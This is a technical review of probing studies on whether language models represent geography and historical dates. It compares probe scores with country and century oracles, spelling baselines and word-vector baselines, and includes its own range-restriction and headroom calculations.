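Abdou and colleagues argue that RSA avoids many weaknesses of probes because it has no parameters to fit. Their own linear map supports this. It gave each colour chip the average of the vectors for the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people chose each word. A chip that most people called green and a few called blue lies between those two words' vectors because of the survey responses. Even random vectors for the 18 words would preserve the proportions of people who chose each word, and a linear map could use those proportions to place the chips. This may be why every representation in the table scores above 0.7. Shuffling the chips' colours doesn't reveal this problem, because it also destroys the link between names and colours. RSA avoids the problem because it compares one vector per word.

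*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) examines a drawback of not fitting by simulating responses and checking which method identifies the features that produced them. Regression estimates a weight for each feature, whereas RSA in its fixed form uses all of them without reweighting. When the irrelevant features were more strongly correlated with each other, RSA picked the right model much less often. The results differed when the simulated responses depended on distances between items, as in some theories of how people categorise things, and neither method was better in every case.

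I find the defence partly convincing for geography. RSA isn't fitted to coordinates from a training set, so a high score can't come from the readout. But a high score can still come from a few clusters, and a low score may mean only that the vectors encode much besides location.

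## How much of the score comes from knowing the country or the century?

The worry that a probe could assemble its map from country labels rests on an assumption. Gurnee and Tegmark, who raised it, expect language models to have a separate, nearly independent feature for each country. Let f_c be 1 for places in country c and 0 for all others, and let φ_c be the average latitude of the training places in that country. Then

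predicted latitude = Σ φ_c f_c

puts every place at the average latitude of its country. A least-squares probe would find these weights by itself, because the best single guess for a group is its average, and a ridge penalty would change them only slightly. Norway's feature doesn't have to resemble Sweden's any more than Chile's.

*MIB* (2025) provides some support for the premise that such features exist. It is a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, and it includes questions about a city's country, continent and language. If a method has isolated the part of the activations that carries the country, changing that part should change answers about the country but not answers about the continent or language. The results generally show that the three can be separated.

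Models also answer questions about countries much better than questions about cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), which tests language models on GPS coordinates, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the right country for 96.8% of locations but the right city for only 23.0%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59.4% and 1.0%. A model that had learned little besides countries would produce this pattern, but so would a model with a continuous map and errors of a few hundred kilometres, because a point that misses a city by 200 km is usually still in the right country. The statistics that researchers use to measure the role of groups are ambiguous in the same way.

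### Shares, oracles and order within groups

The variance of a target splits into a part between groups and a part within them. The between-group share is

η² = Σ n_g(ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where the upper sum runs over groups and the lower one over items, n_g is the number of items in group g, ȳ_g is their average and ȳ is the overall average. The share is 1 if all items in a group have the same value, and 0 if all groups have the same average.

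A group-mean oracle is given each item's true group and predicts the average of the training items in that group. With thousands of items, its R² is close to η². The within-group correlation measures how well predictions track the differences between items in the same group. To compute it, researchers subtract each group's average true value from its true values and its average prediction from its predictions, then correlate the results. If a representation carries only group membership, this correlation is 0. Shifting every prediction for Italy north by the same amount doesn't change it, but swapping the predictions for Milan and Palermo does.

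Barenholtz computed these quantities for 6,690 test places and 7,316 historical figures.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
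| Group-mean oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The between-country share is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and the between-century share is 0.996. Barenholtz concludes that the language models beat word vectors mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and that no representation orders people meaningfully within a century.

The oracle's score shows that a high R² is weak evidence of a detailed map. A representation could reach 0.96 without any information about where places lie within their countries, so Llama's 0.88 doesn't establish that Llama has this information. For dates, a predictor given only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 has an R² of 0.80, slightly above Llama's 0.78.

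For most people, however, the three-label predictor is less accurate than Llama. Its error would exceed 150 years for half of those who died after 1400 (own calculation, assuming deaths spread evenly up to 2021), while Llama's median error over all periods is 95 years. The labels score well because they separate the few ancient figures, who account for much of the variance, from everyone else.

### Any narrow slice gives a share near 1

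The between-century share of 0.996 sounds like a finding about history or language, but it follows from the width of a century. Dates spread evenly over an interval of 100 years have a standard deviation of 100/√12, or about 29 years. The years of death of figures with an entity vector have a standard deviation of 482 years. So

η² ≈ 1 − (29/482)² = 0.996.

The full set of figures has a slightly smaller spread, which gives the same value to three decimals. Using decades instead of centuries would give a share of about 0.99996 (own calculations). The oracle's score does not depend on any language model. It is high because the century label is the year of death without its last two digits, which already gives the oracle most of the answer.

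A gain in R² means the model is better at placing people in the right century, but it doesn't show whether the model has a smooth timeline or a separate category for each century. Reducing dating errors from 200 years to 100 would raise R² in either case.

Countries are different because their borders don't follow lines of latitude, so the share could have been low. It is high because most countries are compact, and any division of the world into compact regions gives a high share. The test places have 273 country labels, which must include territories as well as sovereign states. If the land outside Antarctica were divided into 273 equal squares, each would be about 700 km wide. Even if the places' latitudes had a standard deviation of only 20 degrees, the share between squares would be 0.99 (own calculation), compared with 0.96 for real countries, some of which are very large. The 0.96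 is therefore no evidence that countries matter more to the model than arbitrary squares would.

### How much order should survive?

Llama could have a continuous timeline and still show a correlation of only 0.12 within a century, because its typical error is about 210 years, twice the length of a century. A readout this noisy would correctly order two people who died 80 years apart only about 60% of the time (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors). The within-century correlation should therefore be compared with what a continuous timeline with this much noise would produce.

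To find it, measure the target in units of its own standard deviation, so that its variance is 1. A calibrated probe pulls its predictions towards the average, and one with a given R² produces

ŷ = R²y + u,

where y is the true value measured from the average and u is noise unrelated to it. The noise must have variance R²(1 − R²) for the predictions to have the right spread. Now suppose that the noise has nothing to do with an item's group, and that the slope R² is the same within groups as between them. Subtracting the group averages reduces the variance of y from 1 to w = 1 − η² and leaves the noise almost unchanged if groups are large. Within groups, the covariance between y and ŷ is then R²w, and the variance of ŷ is R⁴w + R²(1 − R²). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

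expected within-group r = R²w / √(w(R⁴w + R²(1 − R²))) = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) ).

For Llama's dates, R² is 0.78 and w is 0.004, so the expected correlation is 0.12, exactly what Barenholtz observed.

Psychologists know this effect as range restriction. An entrance exam may predict grades well among all applicants but poorly among those admitted, because the admitted students all have similar exam scores. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, known as Thorndike's formula:

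ρ = (S/s)r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)).

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, ρ is the correlation in the full population, and s and S are the corresponding standard deviations of the restricted variable. Setting s²/S² = w and solving for r gives the formula above. Applied in its usual direction, the correction turns Llama's within-century 0.12 into an overall correlation of 0.89, compared with the 0.88 implied by its R² (own calculations). The correction assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter everywhere. Pfaffel and colleagues note that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail, but the correction can still be inaccurate in individual cases.

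The table compares the observed correlations with expected values calculated for this report. For continents, the expected values use a between-group share of about 0.74 for latitude and 0.91 for longitude, inferred from how well the country oracle orders places within continents (0.92 and 0.82).

| Target and group | GloVe, expected / observed | Pythia-2.8B, expected / observed | Llama-2-7B, expected / observed |
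|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death, within centuries | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Latitude, within continents | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| Latitude, within countries | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Longitude, within continents | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.51 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Longitude, within countries | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

### Dates look like a noisy timeline

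For dates, the expected and observed values agree to within 0.01 for all three representations, so the low correlations aren't evidence against a continuous timeline. They are some evidence against strict century labels, which would give a correlation of 0. With 7,316 figures, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 0.012, so Llama's 0.12 is far too high to be due to chance (own calculation).

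Graded century labels could still explain the result. Someone who died in 1695 probably shares more vocabulary with the eighteenth century than someone who died in 1605 does. If the model's eighteenth-century feature responds a little to the later person and not to the earlier one, a probe that adds up century features will tend to put them in the right order. At this level of noise, graded labels and a timeline would score about the same. To order people within a century at a correlation of 0.5, a probe would need an R² of about 0.99 and a typical error of about 50 years (own calculation).

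Karkada and colleagues report in their abstract that historical years form a smooth one-dimensional curve in language models' representations, which gives some separate support for the timeline. Their result concerns years rather than people. People's vectors could follow the same curve because dates appear near their names, but this would need its own test.

### Places bunch together by country

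For places, most of the observed correlations fall clearly short of the expected ones. Llama's correlation for latitude within countries would be 0.48 if its errors were plain noise around a continuous map, but it is only 0.35. Rounding in the published between-country share can't explain the gap, since the expected value would still be between 0.45 and 0.50. Within continents, Llama's latitude correlation of 0.80 is almost exactly what the formula gives. So Llama orders places by latitude about as well as the size of its errors allows down to the level of countries, but less well than that within them.

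If one place lies a degree further north than another in the same country, Llama's probe puts it at most about 0.6 degrees further north on average, compared with 0.88 degrees for differences across the whole dataset. The two figures are about 0.44 and 0.76 for Pythia, and 0.15 and 0.47 for GloVe (own calculations, using the noise level implied by R²). The probes therefore place locations in the same country too close together, especially GloVe's.

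This suggests clustering by country, but the model may still store more than country labels. For an obscure village, a model may encode only that the name is Polish. The best prediction is then the middle of Poland, even if the same model encodes precise positions for Warsaw and Kraków. Obscure places in the dataset could therefore produce the clustering. Scoring famous and obscure places separately within each country would help show whether they do.

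The gaps for longitude are larger but harder to interpret, because Fiji and Russia extend across the break in the longitude scale at 180 degrees. This violates the assumption of a straight-line relationship, and the few places affected can add a lot to the variance within countries.

The choice of probe also affects how bunched a map looks. With Chen and colleagues' squared-error probe, countries appeared as shapeless blobs, while their great-circle probe vaguely showed the borders of the United States and China.

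### Why averaging the predictions helps

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the item's true country or century. The scores rose even though this removed all order within groups. For Llama-2-7B, R² went from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.94 for longitude and from 0.78 to 0.94 for year of death. This might suggest that the order within groups was uninformative.

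But averaging also cancels noise. Under the assumptions above, the noise in a large group averages out to almost nothing, and each prediction becomes R² times the group's true average, measured from the overall average. The remaining error has two parts: the variation within groups and the shrinkage of the group averages. The new score is therefore

R² after averaging = 1 − w − (1 − R²)²η².

For dates, this gives 1 − 0.004 − 0.048, or about 0.95, against the observed 0.94. A perfectly continuous timeline with the same noise would show the same rise. The formula gives 0.95 for latitude and 0.96 for longitude, slightly above the observed values (own calculations). Some of that difference comes from countries with too few test places for their errors to cancel. The rest may come from errors shared by all places in a country, but it is too small to conclude much from.

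The replacement also uses the true group, which the probe never receives. If the probe places a medieval bishop in the eighteenth century, averaging moves his predicted date back toward those of other medieval people. The step therefore adds information as well as removing some, so comparing the new score with the original is a poor way to measure how much the order within groups contributes.

### Taking the country out of the activations

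Barenholtz's removal test gives the best evidence on whether the activations carry information about location beyond the country. Each place gets a code with one entry per country, set to 1 for its own country and 0 for the others. Barenholtz fits a regression on the training places to predict the activations from this code, then subtracts the prediction from every place's activations. The remainder contains nothing that a linear function of the country label could have supplied. Barenholtz then trains a new probe to predict latitude and longitude from the remainder. For historical figures, the code has one entry per century.

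Removing country membership from the activations eliminated between a fifth and a quarter of their variance, and removing century membership eliminated less than 4%. R² fell to 0.01 or less for every target in both models. Based on R² alone, the probe's predictions appear to have depended only on country and century.

The within-group correlations give a very different impression.

| Model | Latitude within countries, before / after removal | Longitude within countries, before / after removal | Year of death within centuries, before / after removal |
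|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 / 0.47 | 0.12 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.13 |

After country membership is removed, a new probe orders places within countries much better than the original probe did. If Llama had only one feature per country, the correlation would have fallen to zero. This rules out the simplest version of Gurnee and Tegmark's worry.

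R² collapses because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Once all information about countries is removed, a probe can reach an R² of at most 0.04, even if it orders the places within each country perfectly. A correlation of 0.55 within countries corresponds to 0.55² × 0.04, or about 0.01 (own calculation). R² would collapse in the same way for a perfect map, because its country averages are a function of the country label and would be removed too. R² over all places also changes little with the order within countries. A probe that gets only the country averages right scores 0.96, and adding a correlation of 0.55 within countries raises its score only to 0.97.

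The same arithmetic applies to the three broad eras. After Barenholtz subtracted each era's average vector from the GloVe vectors, they predicted year of death with an R² of 0.04. But only 20% of the variance in year of death lies within eras, so 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 within eras. The formula for a noisy continuous readout gives 0.41 (own calculations). For centuries, R² after removal can't exceed 0.004, so its fall to zero is not evidence for or against a timeline.

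The new probe probably does better within countries because it no longer has to tell them apart. Almost all the variance in the original targets lies between countries, so the original probe gives large weights to whatever distinguishes Spain from the United States. If the model mistakes Toledo, Ohio, for Toledo, Spain, those weights move the prediction across the Atlantic, which is a huge error when ranking American places. The new probe gives those features little weight, so these mistakes cause smaller errors. Llama's original score of 0.35 therefore understates how much information its activations contain about positions within countries, and part of the clustering comes from the probe.

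The test is a limited description of what the model could use, because the removal requires the true country of every test place. It also does not show that the model uses the order. Chen and colleagues tested for use directly by shifting the activations of city names so that a coordinate probe read them more accurately. A classifier that predicted the country from the last layer then improved, and shifts in the opposite direction made it worse. They concluded that the models use an internal map. But the classifier predicted only the country, so the shifts could have produced the same result by strengthening country features. Asking which of two French towns lies further north would be a better test.

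### Smaller regions and larger ones

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model could have features for regions that don't follow national borders, in a hierarchy from large to small. Order within countries doesn't rule this out. Country labels can't contribute to Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.80 on their dataset of US places, but state labels could. The 48 contiguous states average about 170,000 km², which makes a typical state about 410 km across. If the latitudes of US places have a standard deviation of five degrees, predicting latitude from the state alone would give an R² of about 0.95 (own calculation, treating states as equal squares).

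Some of the names contain a state or province. Garg treats what a probe can learn from spelling as one measurable form of the same concern.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for regional features without training a coordinate probe. They ran about 20,000 place names from Italy, the United Kingdom and four US states through the language model Mistral-7B. For each neuron they computed Moran's I, which measures whether places near each other have similar values. In the three layers they examined, 1,841 neurons (15%) had a Moran's I of at least 0.3.

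Some of this similarity comes from the prompts. They named each Italian town with its province, and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so two towns in the same province shared much of their input. The patterns larger than a province are more interesting. The values of one neuron rise from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts never mention north or south. De Sabbata and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only some of which are active at a time. One feature was high across southern Italy and low in the rest of Italy, the United Kingdom and the US states. A hierarchy would need this kind of intermediate level, but a feature that simply responds to the names of southern provinces would look the same.

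Only 67 of the 32,768 features had a clear spatial pattern, and De Sabbata and colleagues describe geographic information as sparse and diffuse. But 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, so only about 154 were ever active, and the 67 make up more than 40% of those (own calculation). Spatial patterns are therefore common among the active features, at least in a network trained only on these place names.

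Nested labels for regions become hard to distinguish from a map when there are enough levels. A model with features for Europe, Italy, southern Italy and Calabria can place a town to within about a hundred kilometres. In a map, the vectors for Calabria and Sicily would be closer together than those for Calabria and Scotland, whereas independent labels would all be equally far apart, and the probe would have to learn their arrangement from its training data. The within-country correlation can't show whether a model has a map of countries or only independent labels for them, because it is computed after subtracting each country's position. Testing this requires leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data and checking where the probe places them.

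## How much is left above spelling and word-association baselines?

A probe on Llama-2-7B predicts the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.88. A readout that uses only which letters occur in the names, with no language model, reaches 0.61. R² measures improvement over a guess that ignores the name, so the 0.88 includes whatever can be predicted from the name alone. How much is left depends on the baseline one subtracts, and researchers have tried baselines based on the spelling of the names and on the associations of the words in them.

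### Floor, ceiling and headroom share

Garg measures probe scores from a higher starting point. The floor is the R² that a declared set of simple inputs, such as the spelling of a name, already reaches. The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could reach from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom, and

headroom share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a share of 1 means it recovers everything available. The share is negative if the probe does worse than the simple inputs.

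Garg tried this on small transformers trained to pool the results of several studies, a task where both reference points have exact values. When the studies became noisier, the R² for a quantity that the model needs to weight them fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The headroom share went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² reflects poorer data rather than a worse representation.

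For place names nobody can calculate the ceiling. "Springfield" alone doesn't determine a location, so the true value is below 1, but it is hard to say how far below. Garg sets it to 1, which simplifies the formula to

headroom share = 1 − (1 − R² of the probe) / (1 − R² of the floor).

This is the share of the spelling readout's squared error that the probe removes. It is an R² that uses the spelling readout as its baseline instead of the mean.

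Setting the ceiling at 1 makes the share too low. The floor makes it too high, because a better readout of the same letters would score higher and leave less for the probe to add. For Llama-2-7B on world places, the published share is 0.70. It would be 0.80 with a ceiling of 0.95, 0.60 with a floor of 0.70, and 0.72 with both (own calculation). The two errors nearly cancel with these values but might not with others, and Garg treats the shares as approximate.

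### What the letters of a name give away

Garg builds the spelling baseline by counting every fragment of two to four characters in each name, such as "ca", "nar" and "anar" in "Canary". Garg then trains four predictors: a ridge regression on the counts, and a small neural network and two sets of decision trees on a compressed version of the counts. The one that does best on part of the training data is scored once on the test names. The names are exactly the strings that Llama-2 received, including rewordings such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and they keep the original split between training and test.

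The fragments nearly determine the name, so in principle they contain nearly all the information in the model's input. The fragment baseline still scores below a readout from the model because it learns from only about 32,000 training places. It can learn that places with "shire" in their names are often in England, but not where a place belongs if its name is unfamiliar and has no telling fragments. The difference between the two scores therefore measures what the language model adds, either from its training text or by processing the name.

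The headroom shares in the table are based on the published probe scores. The error columns give the probe's typical error as a percentage of the spelling readout's error. They were calculated for this report as the square root of one minus the share.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Llama-2-7B: headroom share | Llama-2-7B: error relative to spelling | Llama-2-70B: headroom share | Llama-2-70B: error relative to spelling |
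|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.70 | 55% | 0.77 | 48% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.63 | 61% | 0.75 | 50% |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −0.17 | 108% | 0.04 | 98% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.46 | 73% | 0.58 | 65% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.75 | 50% | 0.86 | 37% |
| *New York Times* headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.21 | 89% | 0.54 | 68% |

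For world-scale geography, spelling accounts for a large part of the raw score, but Llama-2-7B's typical error is still 45% smaller than the spelling readout's. The result is similar for places in the United States, with a slightly smaller margin.

Historical figures and creative works have the same R² with Llama-2-7B, 0.79, but very different headroom shares, 0.46 and 0.75. Some of this difference may come from the train-test split, because the floor depends on the split as well as on the names. Gurnee and Tegmark grouped the split by creator for works but not for historical figures. Training a readout on Stephen King's publication dates therefore doesn't help it date the test titles, since none of them are his, but a readout trained on one medieval "of Castile" can estimate roughly when another lived.

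For headlines, the fragments reflect the events being reported. One headline in the dataset mentions pilgrims who are "Socially Distanced", which dates it to the pandemic even without information about when the article appeared. Llama-2-7B improves on a baseline that uses such clues by only 11%.

For New York City, Llama-2-7B scores below the floor, and Llama-2-70B scores within the floor's margin of error. Garg attributes the high floor to the borough names and numbers that many of the place names contain. In Manhattan, for example, street numbers rise towards the north, so a "125" in a name roughly indicates latitude. The rise in score from 0.22 to 0.36 led Gurnee and Tegmark to suggest that larger models might form detailed maps of cities, but it could equally mean that larger models make better use of the borough names and numbers.

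Llama-2 may still have a map of New York despite these results. The published probes are linear and the spelling readout could be nonlinear, but this difference is unlikely to explain the result, because Gurnee and Tegmark's small neural network scored lower than their linear probe (0.20 against 0.31). A more serious possibility is that the activations have lost some of the spelling and gained other information about location, so a probe could score about the same as the spelling readout for different reasons. One could test this by giving a single readout both the fragments and the activations and measuring how far its score rises above 0.33. Garg defines a version of the headroom share for this test and shows that, apart from sampling error, it can't be lower than the ordinary share.

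### Averaged word vectors

Static word embeddings are trained on billions of words of text, so they capture more than the spelling of a name, but they do not process context. A probe on them shows how much word association alone can recover. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that a linear probe placed cities more accurately from Word2Vec embeddings than from four of the five small language models they tested.

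Barenholtz ran the comparison on the datasets and splits from "Language Models Represent Space and Time", averaging the vectors of the words in each name. GloVe's vectors come from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text. Word2Vec's come from about 100 billion words of Google News and include single entries for many phrases, such as "New York". fastText can also learn from letter sequences within words, so its score may partly reflect the same spelling information as the spelling baseline.

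| Readout | R², world places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged words | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Spelling alone clearly beats averaged GloVe on places, and it does at least as well as all three sets of averaged vectors on both targets. The comparison is inexact because the spelling readout had four predictors to choose from, while the word vectors had only ridge regression and were scored only on names with at least one word in their vocabulary (85% of places for GloVe). Still, averaged GloVe is a weak baseline for a language model, probably in part because averaging discards useful distinctions. The vector for "Dallas County", for example, blends a city in Texas with a very common word. Many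 village names are also too rare to have a good vector, although their endings reveal the country.

The choice of names matters even more. An earlier version of Barenholtz's paper tested GloVe and Word2Vec on 100 well-known cities, 20 of them used for scoring, and reported R² values between 0.66 and 0.87 for latitude and longitude. The best of these looks close to the 0.91 for Llama-2-70B. Barenholtz warned that the datasets weren't matched, but expected the small number of training cities to put the word vectors at a disadvantage. On the full list of places, the word vectors scored only 0.47 to 0.57 even with hundreds of times as many training names, so the famous cities were much easier to locate.

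On matched names, Llama-2-7B scores much higher than GloVe, and most of the lead comes from the network's layers. Before any layer has processed the name, the vector of the last token scores 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as GloVe. Averaging the input vectors over all tokens of the name gives 0.53 and 0.60. The layers raise both scores to 0.88. Reducing Llama's activations to 300 numbers, the length of a GloVe vector, lowers the scores only to 0.86 and 0.87, so longer vectors don't explain the lead.

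Barenholtz also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the activations and subtracted what the map predicted. R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for places, depending on the word vectors, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Subtracting a random part of the activations with the same variance changed almost nothing. The remaining R² for places is about as large as Llama's lead over the word vectors (0.29 to 0.38, own calculation). The activations therefore seem to contain the information in the word vectors and more. Consistent with this, a probe given both the activations and the word vectors scored at most 0.01 higher than one given only the activations.

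### What entity vectors get for free

Entity vectors close much more of the gap. Replacing the average of Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors with its vectors for whole articles raises R² from 0.64 to 0.79 for places and from 0.65 to 0.80 for year of death. Both use the same method and training text, so the gain comes from having a vector for the place or person rather than for the words in the name.

This baseline has two advantages that a language model lacks. The researcher looks up the vector of the correct article, whereas Llama has to infer from the name whether "Georgia" is the country or the American state. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the place names and coordinates too, so every place with an entity vector has an article in the training text. Barenholtz therefore calls the entity vectors an "existence proof" rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations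 are enough to produce most of the probe's performance once someone has identified the place.

For the same reason, entity vectors are not a floor in Garg's strict sense. Garg requires the simple inputs to be part of what the model received, and the input doesn't include which entity an ambiguous name refers to. A model could use every name perfectly and still score below the entity vectors. A headroom share over spelling measures what Llama adds to its input, while a share over entity vectors compares Llama with a baseline that has information Llama didn't receive.

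### One score over several baselines

The table gives Llama-2-7B's headroom share over each baseline, taking an R² of 1 as the ceiling. The spelling shares come from Garg and cover all test names. The other shares were calculated for this report from Barenholtz's scores on the 5,984 places and 4,707 people that have an entity vector. Llama's R² is about 0.90 for those places and 0.82 for those people.

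| Baseline | Its R², places | Llama's share, places | Its R², year of death | Llama's share, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.1 or less |

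For places, the language model's squared error is at most half that of any of these baselines. For dates, the improvement depends almost entirely on the baseline. Llama-2-7B is much more accurate than averaged word vectors but about as accurate as the entity vectors.

A high baseline also makes the share unreliable, because it leaves little headroom. On year of death, the 95% interval for the difference in R² between Llama and the entity vectors runs from −0.04 to 0.05. Dividing by the headroom of 0.20 gives a share between −0.2 and 0.25. For places, the low end of the interval still gives a share of about a third (own calculations, holding the baseline fixed). All these shares are calculated from R², which is based on squared errors, so they don't reflect Llama's advantage on the typical place. Its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'.

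### Why word counts contain a map

That word vectors do this well may seem surprising, since nobody gives them a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues derive it from the way words occur together. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word alone. Then

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

is positive when the two words appear together more often than chance would produce. Methods like Word2Vec approximately choose the vectors whose inner products best reproduce this table. With 300 numbers per word, they keep the 300 strongest patterns in it.

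Now suppose that for some set of words, such as years, M_ij depends only on the distance between them. After allowing for how common each year is, "1912" then appears with "1915" as often as "1962" does with "1965". Karkada and colleagues prove that the patterns in such a table are waves along the timeline, much like those of a vibrating string. If the association between years fades exponentially with distance, over a range σ, the wave with frequency k has the strength

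√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

so slow waves are stronger than fast ones. The slowest wave is low in the early years and high in the late ones, which makes it a rough date by itself. For evenly spaced years, it would predict the date with an R² of between 0.61 and 0.99, depending on how far the associations reach (own calculation from their solution). A linear probe can add faster waves to straighten the curve. In an idealised case, the limit they prove for the unexplained variance shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of patterns the probe uses. Halving it takes twice as many patterns for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

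They checked this with word vectors built from English Wikipedia. For the years from 1900 to 2020, the training error of a linear probe fell at about the predicted rate as they added patterns. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years depart from the assumption. The strongest patterns for the 48 contiguous US states vary slowly across the map, both in the word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For Gemma, they had to leave out the single strongest pattern, which separated two-token names such as West Virginia and New York from the rest. So a crude property of the written name can be more prominent in the activations than geography.

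If geography works like the seasons, the map doesn't depend on place names occurring together. Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months appear near each other, and the vectors still arranged the months in a circle. Enough words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", go with particular seasons to put the months in order. Barenholtz found similar indirect clues to location. Places further east have GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and places further west have vectors closer to those of American university names. Across a smaller set of 86 cities, similarity to "cold" minus similarity to "warm" correlated with latitude at 0.61.

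The theory explains why coordinates are readable from word vectors, but it doesn't predict an R² for 40,000 unevenly spread names. Its central assumption also ignores borders, so it implies that two towns on opposite sides of the Rhine border appear together as often as two German towns the same distance apart. The predictions cluster by country, which suggests that borders do affect how often towns appear together in real text.

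### Two readings of a strong baseline

In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated the world-places experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the probe to predict points on a sphere. The average error, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km), and jacob_drori concluded that language models contain a pretty good linear representation of a globe. The post included no baseline, and it left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them, which probably removed many of the largest errors.

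A commenter called gabrielrecc suspected that very simple models would give a similar picture without modelling the world in any deep sense, just because the names of nearby places are associated in text. Another, gwern, replied that people had been extracting such knowledge from word embeddings from the start, which was one reason some rejected the claim that language models do anything special. "It's a modus ponens/tollens thing," gwern added. Both sides can accept that if a map recovered by a probe is evidence of a world model, then word vectors have one too. People who trust the map conclude that word vectors contain more information about the world than anyone had assumed, while people who find it obvious that word vectors have no world model conclude that the map is no evidence of one.

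Barenholtz's paper supports both conclusions. It argues that decodability alone is not enough, and its earlier version also praises the "remarkable and underappreciated capacity" of simple word vectors. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a model of the world.

A third commenter, whestler, defended the stronger view of language models, arguing that a model must compress text into something that resembles reality to predict it well, and can then infer facts the text never states, such as the distance between two places that nobody mentions together. This is a better argument than a high R², but the experiment with the months weakens it. Simple word vectors also recovered the order of months whose joint appearances had been erased, so large models are not the only ones that can infer a relation the text doesn't state directly.

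The deflationary reading is a convincing objection to inferring from a high probe score that a model has a kind of structure only a language model could have. It is a much less convincing reason to think that text-trained models contain little geography, because a baseline with an R² of 0.79 contains a great deal of it. Llama also still leads on places. The deflationary reading is stronger for dates, where fixed vectors for the right people do as well as Llama-2-7B in R².

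### Larger and newer models

Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and recommends running the baseline against larger ones, which may encode more than coarse sorting. Garg's floors already make this possible for Llama-2-70B, because they need only the names and the published scores. Llama-2-70B has a higher headroom share than Llama-2-7B on all six datasets, with differences from 0.07 on world places to 0.33 on headlines. Against averaged fastText vectors, its share is about 0.78 for places and 0.61 for year of death, compared with 0.71 and 0.50 for Llama-2-7B (own calculation, ignoring the names that fastText doesn't cover). The floors don't depend on the language model, so anyone who probes a model from 2026 on the same names and split can reuse them.

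Studies of newer models tend to use other baselines or targets. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, probed Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters for statistics such as unemployment and income in 3,142 US counties. Rank correlations rose steadily with model size. Their baseline was the model's own written answer, which the probe beat by 16 percentage points on average for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The written answers were as good or better for common statistics such as population. This shows that activations can contain more than a model writes down, but not how much can be predicted from a county's name alone. They did block one spelling cue by testing each probe only on counties from states it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't simply learn an average for "California".

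*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared text baselines with probes of Llama 3.1 8B on a different task, identifying which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the classification right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for baselines using word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings. The headroom share over the best baseline is about 0.36 (own calculation).

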